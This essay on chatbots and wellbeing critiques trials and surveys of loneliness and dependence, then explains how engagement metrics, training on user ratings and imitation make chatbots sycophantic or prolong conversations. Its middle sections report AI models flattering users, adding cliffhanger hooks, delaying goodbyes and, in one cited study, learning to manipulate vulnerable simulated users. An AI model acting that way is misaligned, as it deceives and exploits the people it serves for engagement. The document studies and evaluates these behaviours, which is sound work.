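A chatbot could affect Dana's wellbeing without changing any of her opinions. Her evening conversations with it might make her less lonely, or they might replace evenings with friends. Researchers have some evidence for both. They find the benefits mainly soon after a conversation and the harms mainly in surveys taken months apart. The average long-term effects look small.

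### One trial, two sets of results

The best-known test of how regular use affects people is a 28-day ChatGPT trial with 981 people in nine groups. In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported small differences between the groups at the end of the trial. A negative number in the table means a lower score.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
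| Expressive voice against text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics against free choice of topic | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

On these figures, voice was slightly better for people than text, and personal conversations left them lonelier but less dependent. The differences in loneliness were all less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. The advantages of voice faded with heavier use. People who talked a lot to the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than people who typed a lot.

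A later version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports in its abstract no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The abstract gives no reason for the change, but a weakness in the March analysis may partly explain it. The researchers had compared the chatbot versions after adjusting for how long each person talked. The assigned version affected that time, with people spending longer on the voice versions, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create a difference that isn't there.

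Suppose voice is more fun than text but has no effect on loneliness. People having a bad month talk for eight minutes a day with either version. People having a good month talk for four minutes with text and eight with voice. Among those who talk for eight minutes, the text users are all having a bad month, while the voice users also include everyone having a good one. If we compare only these people, the voice users will look less lonely, even though voice did not reduce their loneliness.

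The number of comparisons may also have contributed. Testing two voices and two sets of topics on four outcomes each makes 16 comparisons before any further analysis, so one or two false positives would not be surprising. But several of the March results were too strong for this to explain them fully. The trial may still have missed small effects, but it is no longer good evidence that talking aloud to a chatbot protects people from loneliness.

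### Why heavier users looked worse off

One result remained after the revision: people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month worse off, whichever version they had. In the March analysis, they were lonelier, socialised less, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. But they chose how long to talk, so the extra use may not have caused these differences. An invented example shows how large a gap could appear even if the chatbot were harmless.

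Take 100 people who all start out equally lonely. During the month, 20 of them lose a job or a partner and finish at 2.8 on the loneliness scale, and the other 80 finish at 2.2. The chatbot has no effect on anyone. But people in trouble have more to talk about, so 15 of the 20 become heavy users, compared with 15 of the 80. The averages are:

heavy users: (15 × 2.8 + 15 × 2.2) / 30 = 2.50

light users: (5 × 2.8 + 65 × 2.2) / 70 = 2.24

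The heavy users finish 0.26 points lonelier than the rest. Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, wouldn't remove the gap, because what made the heavy users lonelier happened after that first measurement. Even if the chatbot had comforted every heavy user enough to lower their score by 0.1 points, they would still have finished 0.16 points lonelier.

Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. Every group used ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could account for both.

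### Against word games and against another person

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, a 21-day trial by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, included people who weren't using a chatbot. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day on either Replika or word games, and the games proved more habit-forming. They completed four surveys, which included a 20-question loneliness scale and an 18-question social health scale with items such as "I feel I belong in my community".

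In a trial comparing Replika with word games, Replika made no significant difference to people's social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison at the end would reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, so a large effect is unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small one. Kirk's much larger trial also found no clear average effect of a chatbot's warmth on health, and it is stronger evidence on that narrower point. The Replika trial also couldn't detect a benefit that both activities shared, such as ten minutes of either one cheering people up by the same small amount.

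Some participants thought Replika had affected their social lives. They tended to see it as more humanlike, with a mind or feelings of its own, and people who wanted company more at the start were more likely to see it that way. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that wanting connection leads people to see a chatbot as humanlike, which then gives it more influence on their relationships. However, they hadn't varied how humanlike Replika seemed, so the order of events is uncertain. They also measured the size of the impact without its direction. They asked people to rate the effect on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, with 4 as neutral, then counted the distance from 4. Someone who answered 2 because Replika had come between them and their family got the same score as someone who answered 6 because it had helped them make up after an argument.

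Results are more favourable when researchers look at how people feel after talking to an AI companion. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues found signs in reviews of companion apps that the apps eased loneliness. Reviews are weak evidence, because people who got nothing from an app may have deleted it without writing one. But the researchers also found, in a direct comparison, that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person.

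That is a considerable benefit for someone who is alone at midnight, but it doesn't mean a chatbot can replace a friend. Talking to a person may lead to an invitation for next week or help with moving house, which wouldn't show up in a measure of how lonely someone feels straight afterwards. Study participants who talk to a person are also usually paired with a stranger, who is easier for a chatbot to match than an old friend.

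### A year of companionship

Experiments have lasted weeks, so evidence about longer use comes from tracking people who use chatbots as they please. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, studied more than 2,000 adults over 12 months. The participants came from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and answered four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

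The result depends on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots were lonelier later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Perhaps feelings of isolation change first, and a wider sense of connection takes more than a year to follow. Or the link on the single question may be a fluke, which is more likely when researchers explore several measures than when they commit to one in advance. Folk and Dunn urge caution for this reason. Their study gives stronger evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonelier.

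Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, looked at people who were already using a companion app. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured three things about people's use:

- interaction intensity, meaning how far talking to chatbots had become part of everyday life
- companionship use, meaning how far people treated the chatbots as company
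- self-disclosure, meaning how much they confided

Heavy users mostly remained heavy users, and many began using the chatbots in more personal ways. People with higher interaction intensity in the first survey later used the chatbots more for companionship and confided in them more, even after accounting for how much they had done so at the start. This resembles Dana's shift from asking about spreadsheets to discussing her marriage, though all these people had chosen a companion app. However, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots by the second survey.

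Zhang and colleagues then tested whether use was associated with lower wellbeing, measured by questions on life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and support. They found only an indirect link between use in the first survey and lower wellbeing a year later. People who had used the chatbots heavily tended to keep doing so, and those who were using them heavily in the second survey had somewhat lower wellbeing. The estimated indirect effect was tiny, with wellbeing 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of earlier use.

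The researchers argue that chatbots take time away from people. In the second survey, heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. For interaction intensity, the path through human contact is the product of the two links:

−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024

Zhang and colleagues write that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the association, but their figures don't support this. Contact explains 0.024 of the total link of about −0.084 between use and wellbeing, or a little over a quarter. A direct link of −0.06 remained after they accounted for contact. It was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.074), but it was more than twice as large as the link through contact, which was significant.

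A bigger problem for the argument is that the first survey didn't ask about time spent with people, so the researchers can't tell whether anyone's social life shrank after they started using a chatbot. Someone whose closest friend moved abroad might start talking to Character.AI to fill the gap. They would have less human contact, lower wellbeing and heavier chatbot use, as the theory of displacement predicts, but the chatbot wouldn't have caused the loss of contact.

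Participants also had to have used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three characters, and about half had used it for more than a year. The sample therefore left out people who had tried it and lost interest, and any effect of the first few months was already part of the starting scores. Those who returned a year later were lighter users and had lower wellbeing at the start than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues corrected statistically for such differences, but they couldn't correct for any they hadn't measured.

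Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of Reddit posts from around the time people started using Replika. These users wrote more about relationships than comparison groups did, but also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The university presents this as causal evidence. The study's interviews suggest a reason for doubt, since many of the 18 companion users interviewed said they had turned to AI when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. A breakup could lead someone both to download Replika and to write more distressed posts, and people in a comparison group matched on earlier posts wouldn't necessarily be going through one.

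### Whom people want to confide in

People's preferences may change before their social lives do. Shi and colleagues report that preference for confiding in humans fell by 10.3% and preference for confiding in AI rose by 11.6%. These results come from the same 981 people as the ChatGPT trial, and two of the paper's four authors also worked on that trial. The paper therefore adds a new measure to the trial but does not independently confirm that chatbots draw people away from each other.

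Participants who could talk about anything are the most similar to Dana, and their results fell between those for personal and non-personal topics. Their preference for humans fell by 5.4%, while their preference for AI rose by 9.5%. The difference suggests that people can come to like AI more as a confidant without an equal drop in their preference for humans.

This can be consistent with the revised finding that the assigned conditions had no significant effects, because that finding concerned loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. A month of personal conversations could change whom people say they would talk to without yet changing how lonely they are. Topics were assigned at random, so they are also a more plausible cause of these shifts than extra minutes are of heavy users' loneliness. However, Shi and colleagues give no significance tests for the shifts,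 so it is hard to know how far to trust the exact percentages. People who had spent four weeks answering daily prompts, such as what they were most grateful for, may also have guessed what the researchers were interested in.

Whether such a shift is harmful depends on what people do next. Shi and colleagues expect it to reinforce itself, because people return to whatever comforted them last time, and a chatbot is always available and never irritable. Friends may come to seem demanding by comparison. But a man who has never told anyone about his panic attacks might practise describing them to a chatbot and then tell his brother. The trial recorded only preferences, so it can't show whether people went on to confide in others more or withdrew from them.

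Long-term chatbot use may also affect the wellbeing of users' friends and family, whom none of these studies surveyed. Zhang and colleagues note that when users give their attention to an AI companion instead of friends and family, those people lose company and support too. If Dana stops calling her sister to talk about her marriage and asks ChatGPT instead, Dana's wellbeing scores might hold steady while her sister becomes lonelier.

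### Is it addiction?

Some researchers describe the most intense use as an addiction. They usually borrow their criteria from gambling, gaming or drug use. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of how researchers define problematic AI use, lists three that come up often:

- salience, meaning that the chatbot dominates a person's thoughts
- tolerance, meaning that the person needs more and more of it
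- withdrawal, meaning that going without it is distressing

The review also notes that addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis.

*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025) argues that heavy or habitual ChatGPT use shouldn't be called an addiction without convincing evidence of harm and impaired control. Researchers had already produced at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. The paper compares this to earlier panics about new technologies and to other attempts to treat everyday habits as illnesses.

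The objection has force because the borrowed addiction criteria can fit sensible behaviour, such as a student's reliance on a library or on ChatGPT. If her coursework gets harder each term, she will use ChatGPT more, which looks like tolerance. If ChatGPT goes down the night before a deadline, she will be upset, which looks like withdrawal.

For this reason, high estimates of how common the problem is deserve particular suspicion. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* reports that about 38% of respondents showed at least mild maladaptive use. But its measure includes cognitive offloading (handing mental work to the AI), which may be bad for a student's education but is also the product's main purpose. The researchers then put 30 at-risk students through six months of exercise, after which 25 were back in the normal range and the average score had dropped from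 48.87 to 34.50. There was no comparison group, and the scores might have dropped without the exercise, because people picked for high scores tend to score lower next time anyway and exams may have finished. If most "addicted" students recover that readily, the scale may have measured the effects of a busy term more often than a disorder.

Researchers who take chatbot addiction seriously also have a reasonable case. Psychiatrists recognise gambling as an addiction even though it involves no drug, so there is no reason in principle why chatbots couldn't be addictive too. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study of young adults in Bogotá in which, under some conditions, AI tools were more rewarding than money. It also cites a finding that Danish school students who used chatbots for friendly conversation were lonelier than those who didn't use them. Neither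 finding is decisive, because someone with an essay due might rationally prefer an hour of ChatGPT to a small payment, and lonely teenagers have more reason to befriend a chatbot. But researchers can't provide the evidence of lost control that critics ask for unless they try to measure it, and their early scales may well be crude even if the problem is real.

The two sides disagree less about individual cases than about the label. If Dana resolves every night to stop at eleven, is still typing at three, and has had two warnings for being late to work, she has a problem that deserves treatment, whatever anyone calls it. Such people exist, and some of those in the delusional spirals that Moore and colleagues studied suffered far worse harm. Researchers lack good evidence of how common such problems are. Serious problems were rare in the year-long follow-up by Suh and colleagues, but that study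 was small. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* reviews how compulsive use might develop, but its literature search was not systematic and it did not formally grade the studies it found, so it can't establish how common the problems are either.

### Fitting the findings together

Talking to a chatbot can bring relief after each conversation even if wellbeing worsens over a year. Suppose Dana's loneliness is 50 out of 100 each evening, falls to 40 after she talks to the chatbot, and returns to 50 by the next evening. If the habit gradually leads her to turn down invitations, her loneliness might be 55 each evening a year later and still fall to 45 after each conversation. A researcher who tested her before and after one conversation would find a 10-point benefit in either year, while one who surveyed her every January would find that she had become lonelier. Both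 findings would be correct, but Dana would probably agree with the first because she feels the relief every night and hardly notices the gradual rise. Nobody has yet shown that this happens, but the possibility is a reason not to judge the effects of a year's use by how people feel right after a conversation.

The amount of use varies widely between studies. In the ChatGPT trial, people averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65. Guingrich and Graziano asked for ten minutes. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants such as ChatGPT. The experiments that found little or no effect therefore tested brief use, and they provide little evidence about people who talk for hours. Studies that include those people haven't controlled how much they talk.

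Averages can also hide what happens to a minority. Suppose that regular use makes 2% of people worse by a full standard deviation, which would be a serious decline, and does nothing to the other 98%. The average would move by only:

0.02 × 1 = 0.02 standard deviations

None of the trials was nearly large enough to detect that, but among a million users it would be 20,000 people. Those at risk may be the ones with few other people to turn to. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. These people also have the most to gain from a good conversation, and a study that measures them once can't show whether the companion is making things worse or helping them through a bad week. By contrast, participants in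 the ChatGPT trial were only moderately lonely on average, and 71.5% had never used a companion app.

A chatbot's effect on wellbeing also depends on what it replaces. De Freitas and colleagues compared it with talking to a person, Guingrich and Graziano with word games, and Fang and colleagues with other versions of itself. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, the five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues, the comparison group could still use AI, so the experiment tested the effect of extra use rather than of any use. The same conversation could be better for someone than lying awake and worse than dinner with a friend, so studies using different comparisons would report different effects. Dana's chats at eleven, when her friends are asleep, probably do little harm beyond the lost sleep, but her chats at seven might do more because they could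 replace time with those friends.

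## Why do chatbots come to seek engagement?

Suppose Dana types goodnight at eleven, the chatbot replies, "Already? You never told me what your sister said," and she stays another twenty minutes. She can't tell from the reply alone why the chatbot said it. The company may have wanted this, because it earns more when people stay and come back. Training on users' ratings may have produced the reply without anyone at the company asking for it. Or the model may just be copying how people say goodbye.

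### What companies earn and test

An app that shows adverts earns more when people open it more often. On HiWaifu, one of the companion apps in *Playing Games with My Heart*, a full-screen video advert plays every time the user opens a chat, and a pop-up suggests similar characters every time the user closes one. In-app purchases also depend on visits, since people buy virtual currency while using the app. Subscribers pay the same fee however long they talk, but those who stop coming back will probably cancel. Competition adds to the pressure, as the number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 by July 2025. General assistants may come to depend on adverts too. Gulati and Oliver point to announcements that ChatGPT's replies may include advertising, which would give OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations.

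Product teams usually choose between versions of a chatbot with an A/B test, in which a random share of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. The version they choose depends on what they measure. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app Chai trained a model on past conversations to filter out replies unlikely to keep people talking. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%. A later paper on the same app, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), defines engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. In *PaRT* (2025), the average conversation grew from 297 to 362 seconds when the chatbot brought up topics itself.

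The most detailed account comes from Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), whose stated goal was to increase engagement with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers ran seven-day tests that measured "breadth", which is how regularly people used the characters, and "depth", which is how much they used them in total, excluding anyone who didn't use them at all. Seven of the eight models released after the launch improved on the previous version, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. One improvement came from letting the model send pictures that users hadn't asked for. The researchers also tracked safety and needless refusals, but they report no measure of whether users were better off.

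Even a mental health chatbot can have an engagement target. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI tests new instructions for its support chatbot, Ash. The company first rejects any version that does worse on tests of safety or sycophancy. It then adopts the remaining version that most increases the share of people who return the next day, or keeps the current version if none does better. A return visit may mean that Ash helped, but somebody who felt better might have no reason to come back so soon.

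### How ratings become a reward

A company can also end up with an engaging chatbot by training it to give replies that people like. In a common method, people pick the better of two replies to the same message. The company uses their choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a reply. The company then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

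Imagine that Dana writes that her manager criticised her report in front of the whole team. Reply A tells her she did nothing wrong and that he is obviously threatened by her. Reply B sympathises, then asks whether any of the criticism was fair. The figures are invented:

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters who prefer it today | 70% | 30% |
| Average rating of such advice a month later, out of 10 | 5 | 7 |

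A standard reward model sets the gap between two scores so that it matches the raters' choices:

score of A − score of B = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

Training then shifts the chatbot towards the reply with the higher score. In a simplified form:

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(strength of training × gap in scores)

If the chatbot was equally likely to give either reply, the odds of reply A were 1 to 1 before training. With a training strength of 3, the new odds are e^(3 × 0.85), or about 13 to 1, so the chatbot now gives reply A 93% of the time, even though only 70% of raters preferred it. The ratings from a month later had no influence because the company never collected them.

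Real preferences may not reverse like this. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people still found the warm chatbot more engaging at the end, though by a smaller margin than at the start, so training on first-day ratings would have favoured the same chatbot.

There is better evidence that rewards often favour agreement over correction. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, publicly available reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average. When the researchers had a chatbot write several replies and keep the one with the highest score, it agreed with users more often on those questions and corrected them more often on the rest. Training on preferences can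 therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the reward model. The researchers suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as happens with thumbs-up buttons, but they did not test this.

Training a chatbot to win approval can also make it do less to prolong conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant to earn more of the heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. The most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant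 conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations, sometimes when the user wasn't leaving.

Training on feedback could also affect a few people much more than the rest. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate those who rewarded manipulation, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The models behaved properly with everyone else. Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, but the experiment shows how a company that looks only at average behaviour could miss the problem.

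### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained about extravagant flattery. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

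OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user also made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

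Before its release, the GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

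*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that people who tried the update in those tests preferred its replies and were also more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the update was too eager to keep conversations going. If this account is right, training on ratings helped produce the behaviour, and the higher rate of daily return then helped it through the final selection. OpenAI itself says only that its A/B tests look at ratings, comparisons between replies and "usage patterns".

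The thumbs signal can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which did not have the April changes. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, described more than one recent update as too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them.

### Copying people

A chatbot might also ask Dana to stay because people do this in the text it learned from. A language model first learns to predict the next words in a large collection of text. In novels, film scripts and online chats, people often say "already?" or remember one more thing as somebody leaves. A model can learn to do the same without being rewarded for keeping anyone talking. Developers then train it on example replies, which it also imitates. If most of the examples end with a friendly question, many of its replies will too.

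The closest test of this idea concerns sycophancy rather than goodbyes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. The models answered multiple-choice questions, sometimes with an added claim such as "I think the answer is B". Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards the suggested answer, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong.

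The researchers also let the models answer first, then objected: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The text-prediction models mostly kept their correct answers. Every version with further training abandoned them more often, even those trained on example replies but not yet on preferences. In the Tülu-3 family, the version trained only on examples gave in most, and preference training then reduced this. In the OLMo-2 family, the models gave in more after each stage of training.

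These results weaken the common assumption that sycophancy comes from ratings alone. Imitation is hard to separate from approval, though, because developers may choose the examples according to what people like. Meta, for instance, had models write several replies to real users' messages, kept the ones its reward model scored highest, and trained the next version to imitate them. Yao and colleagues also tested fairly small models in two-turn conversations, so their results can't show where a habit of prolonging evening chats would begin.

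### The companies' case

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it tracks return visits instead of time spent because it regards return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, while spending less time in it is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also argues that its interests match its users' because people who get real help will keep subscribing. Its *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes people using ChatGPT for everyday work such as checking spreadsheets and redrafting emails. Many return visits must be for tasks like these, which needn't involve any emotional pull.

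Long conversations also cost money. For every new reply, the model has to take account of the conversation so far. If each exchange adds 300 tokens (words or parts of words), 10 exchanges involve:

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 16,500 tokens

For 100 exchanges, the total is 1,515,000, or about 92 times as many. Companies can avoid much of the repeated work by storing earlier calculations, but a long chat still costs more than a short one. A subscriber who talks for hours every evening may therefore be less profitable than one who asks three questions a day. This argument doesn't apply to return visits, and it is weaker for apps that show adverts or charge for extra messages.

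Companies can also reasonably say that many people want warmth. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. The protests show that the model's personality mattered to these users, but they don't show whether using it was good for them.

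According to the newspaper's interviews, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure inside OpenAI by April 2025. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Four employees described his message, which linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The goal is consistent with OpenAI's public statement, but it gives staff a reason to favour a warmer chatbot if warmth brings people back.

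Some employees had raised concerns long before. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, thought it was risky to let Replika use the company's technology. She told the newspaper that training chatbots to keep people coming back was dangerous and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her account is evidence that people at OpenAI knew about the risk, but not that the company intended to make anyone dependent. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Their claims are allegations, but internal records that emerge in court could help show what the company knew and why it made particular choices.

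### Telling the causes apart

To find out why a chatbot asked Dana to stay, an investigator would need access to its training history and the company's records:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Product choice | Instructions to prolong conversations, or records of staff choosing a version because people stayed longer or returned more often |
| Training on approval | Such replies become more common during training on ratings, and less common when developers repeat the training without them |
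| Imitation | Such replies are already common before the model has been trained on ratings |

An investigator could send the same thousand goodbyes to a saved copy of the model from each stage of training and count the replies that encourage the user to stay. The investigator could also check how the reward model scores such replies. If it consistently scores "Already?" above "Goodnight, sleep well", training on those scores should make replies that encourage the user to stay more common.

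The effect would also depend on what the reward model had learned to predict. A signal based on heart reactions encouraged Meta's assistant to say goodbye. A signal based on whether the user keeps talking should instead encourage an assistant to prolong the conversation, for example by asking questions, which give people a reason to reply. Nie and colleagues used a prediction of whether the user would continue within ten minutes to help select training examples. A company that trains on such a signal has made a product choice, even if nobody there wrote or wanted any particular clingy reply.

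A chatbot can come to seek engagement for more than one reason. For example, a model might pick up the habit of delaying goodbyes from human conversation, without the company intending it. The company might then choose to keep the habit because an A/B test shows that people return more often.

People outside a company usually see only its finished chatbot. The audit of farewells on companion apps and the rise in relationship-seeking across 100 models show how chatbots behave, but any of these causes could explain either result. Any of them could also explain the teasers that irritated ChatGPT users in March 2026. To explain the teasers, an investigator would need to know what OpenAI changed in its 3 March update, whether earlier versions of the model already produced them, and what the company's tests had shown about return visits.

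## What can designers and lawmakers do about it?

A company can stop its chatbot from delaying goodbyes without knowing why it does so. It can test each new model for this kind of behaviour and hold back the ones that do badly.

### Testing before release

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind, first released in May 2026. The researchers first wrote a design code, with advice from psychologists, safety staff at AI companies and lawyers involved in lawsuits over harm to young users. Under the code, a chatbot should be open about being a machine and should not manufacture intimacy or prolong a conversation beyond what the user came for. The test covers nine rules, including bans on flattery, invented life stories and "engagement hooks".

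A judging model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, receives a user's message, a chatbot's reply and one rule, and decides whether the reply breaks the rule. For engagement hooks, its instructions list eight things to look for. One is cliffhangers, including "deliberately withholding information that could be given at once", which fits the ChatGPT teasers of March 2026. The list also includes making users feel guilty for being away and saying "I'm here whenever you need me", which many people would call ordinary kindness. None of the eight counts if the user asked for a chatty companion.

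The messages come from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT logs. Huang and colleagues searched 1.4 million English conversations with a series of increasingly capable models. They kept 322 casual opening messages that had led ChatGPT to break a rule. Models then rewrote other messages to make violations more likely, which added 647. Each chatbot in the test writes one reply to each message.

Seven people tried to tell the rewritten messages from real ones and were right only 29% of the time. The researchers conclude that the two are indistinguishable, but people who were guessing would be right about half the time. These people seem to have noticed a difference and misread it, perhaps because the rewritten messages match their idea of a real message better than real ones do.

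Six people also checked the judge's decisions on 90 replies. They agreed with the judge 86.7% of the time and with each other 88.9% of the time. Agreement with the judge was lower in a second check, on engagement hooks, where people agreed with each other on 95% of the replies and with the judge on 82.5%. Two other judging models ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order as Claude, but GPT-5.4 found hooks in 79.3% of the replies it checked for them, while Claude found them in 49.3% of the same replies. The test is therefore much better at comparing chatbots than at measuring how often one of them uses a hook.

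| Model | Checks failed on the first reply | Checks failed in conversations of two to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (xAI, September 2026) | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, September 2026) | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google, September 2026) | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | 39.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview (Alibaba, April 2026) | 55.6% | 67.0% |

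(In the longer conversations, one bad reply out of several is enough to fail a check, which pushes those figures up.)

xAI's models went from the worst score of all 26 tested, 67.3% for Grok 3, to the best in 19 months, so developers can evidently change this behaviour quickly. They don't get the change for free with a more capable model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 beat Grok 4.7 on general ability but broke more rules, and giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to think made no difference. Companies could have trained their September models on the opening messages, which were public by then. But Huang and colleagues kept the longer conversations secret, and the four September models finished in the same order on those.

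The scores don't describe everyday use, because the test includes a check only if ChatGPT or one of three older models had broken that rule in reply to that message. The researchers also sent the messages without the standing instructions that companies add in their apps, so GPT-6 Astra's score is not quite a score for ChatGPT. A chatbot could also pass by being curt. *CompanionBench* (2026) describes a test in Chinese and English that is meant to separate good support from mere warmth, for example by checking whether a chatbot challenges people at the right times.

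### What a simulated user leaves out

Real conversations that drift as far as Dana's are rare in public data, so researchers also have models play the user. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) uses four invented characters, including a recently widowed retiree and a married lawyer with a question about a difficult friendship. Each character begins with an ordinary request, then over up to 12 turns increasingly treats the chatbot as a person, a loved one, a substitute for other people, or all three. In a control version, the character does none of these.

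As scored by one judging model, six of the eight chatbots encouraged the attachment significantly more under all three kinds of pressure together than in the control version. A second judge's scores for the conversations correlated well with the first's overall (0.80), but the two sets of scores led to opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons. Most of the agreement came from the large differences between chatbots. Scores for conversations with the same chatbot show whether pressure changed its behaviour, and there the average correlation was only 0.47. A company that relied on one judge could pass a model that another judge would fail.

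Twelve turns might take Dana one evening. The simulated widower can write as if a week has gone by, but no week has passed in which he could turn down an invitation, sleep badly or grow tired of the chatbot. He is also instructed to keep pushing after the chatbot resists, when a real person might stop or leave. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that only studies of real users over time can show effects on attachment and dependence.

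Small failure rates also add up. Suppose a chatbot puts a hook in one reply out of 20, and Dana reads 30 replies an evening:

30 × 0.05 = 1.5 hooks an evening, or about 550 a year

A tester who saw 95% of replies pass might reasonably approve that chatbot.

### Design measures and their evidence

With **clean endings**, the chatbot says goodbye when the user does. This measure has the best evidence, because people in De Freitas's randomised experiment left much sooner after a neutral goodbye. The wellbeing app Flourish shows that a commercial product can work this way. Chen and Hiniker would also have companion chatbots accept breakups gracefully. Nobody has shown that clean endings leave people happier or less dependent months later.

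**A chatbot should share useful information instead of withholding it** to keep the user curious. Users lose nothing from this. People hardly seem to hold a single curiosity hook against a company, so complaints alone may not get rid of hooks. De Freitas's experiments did not test this measure separately.

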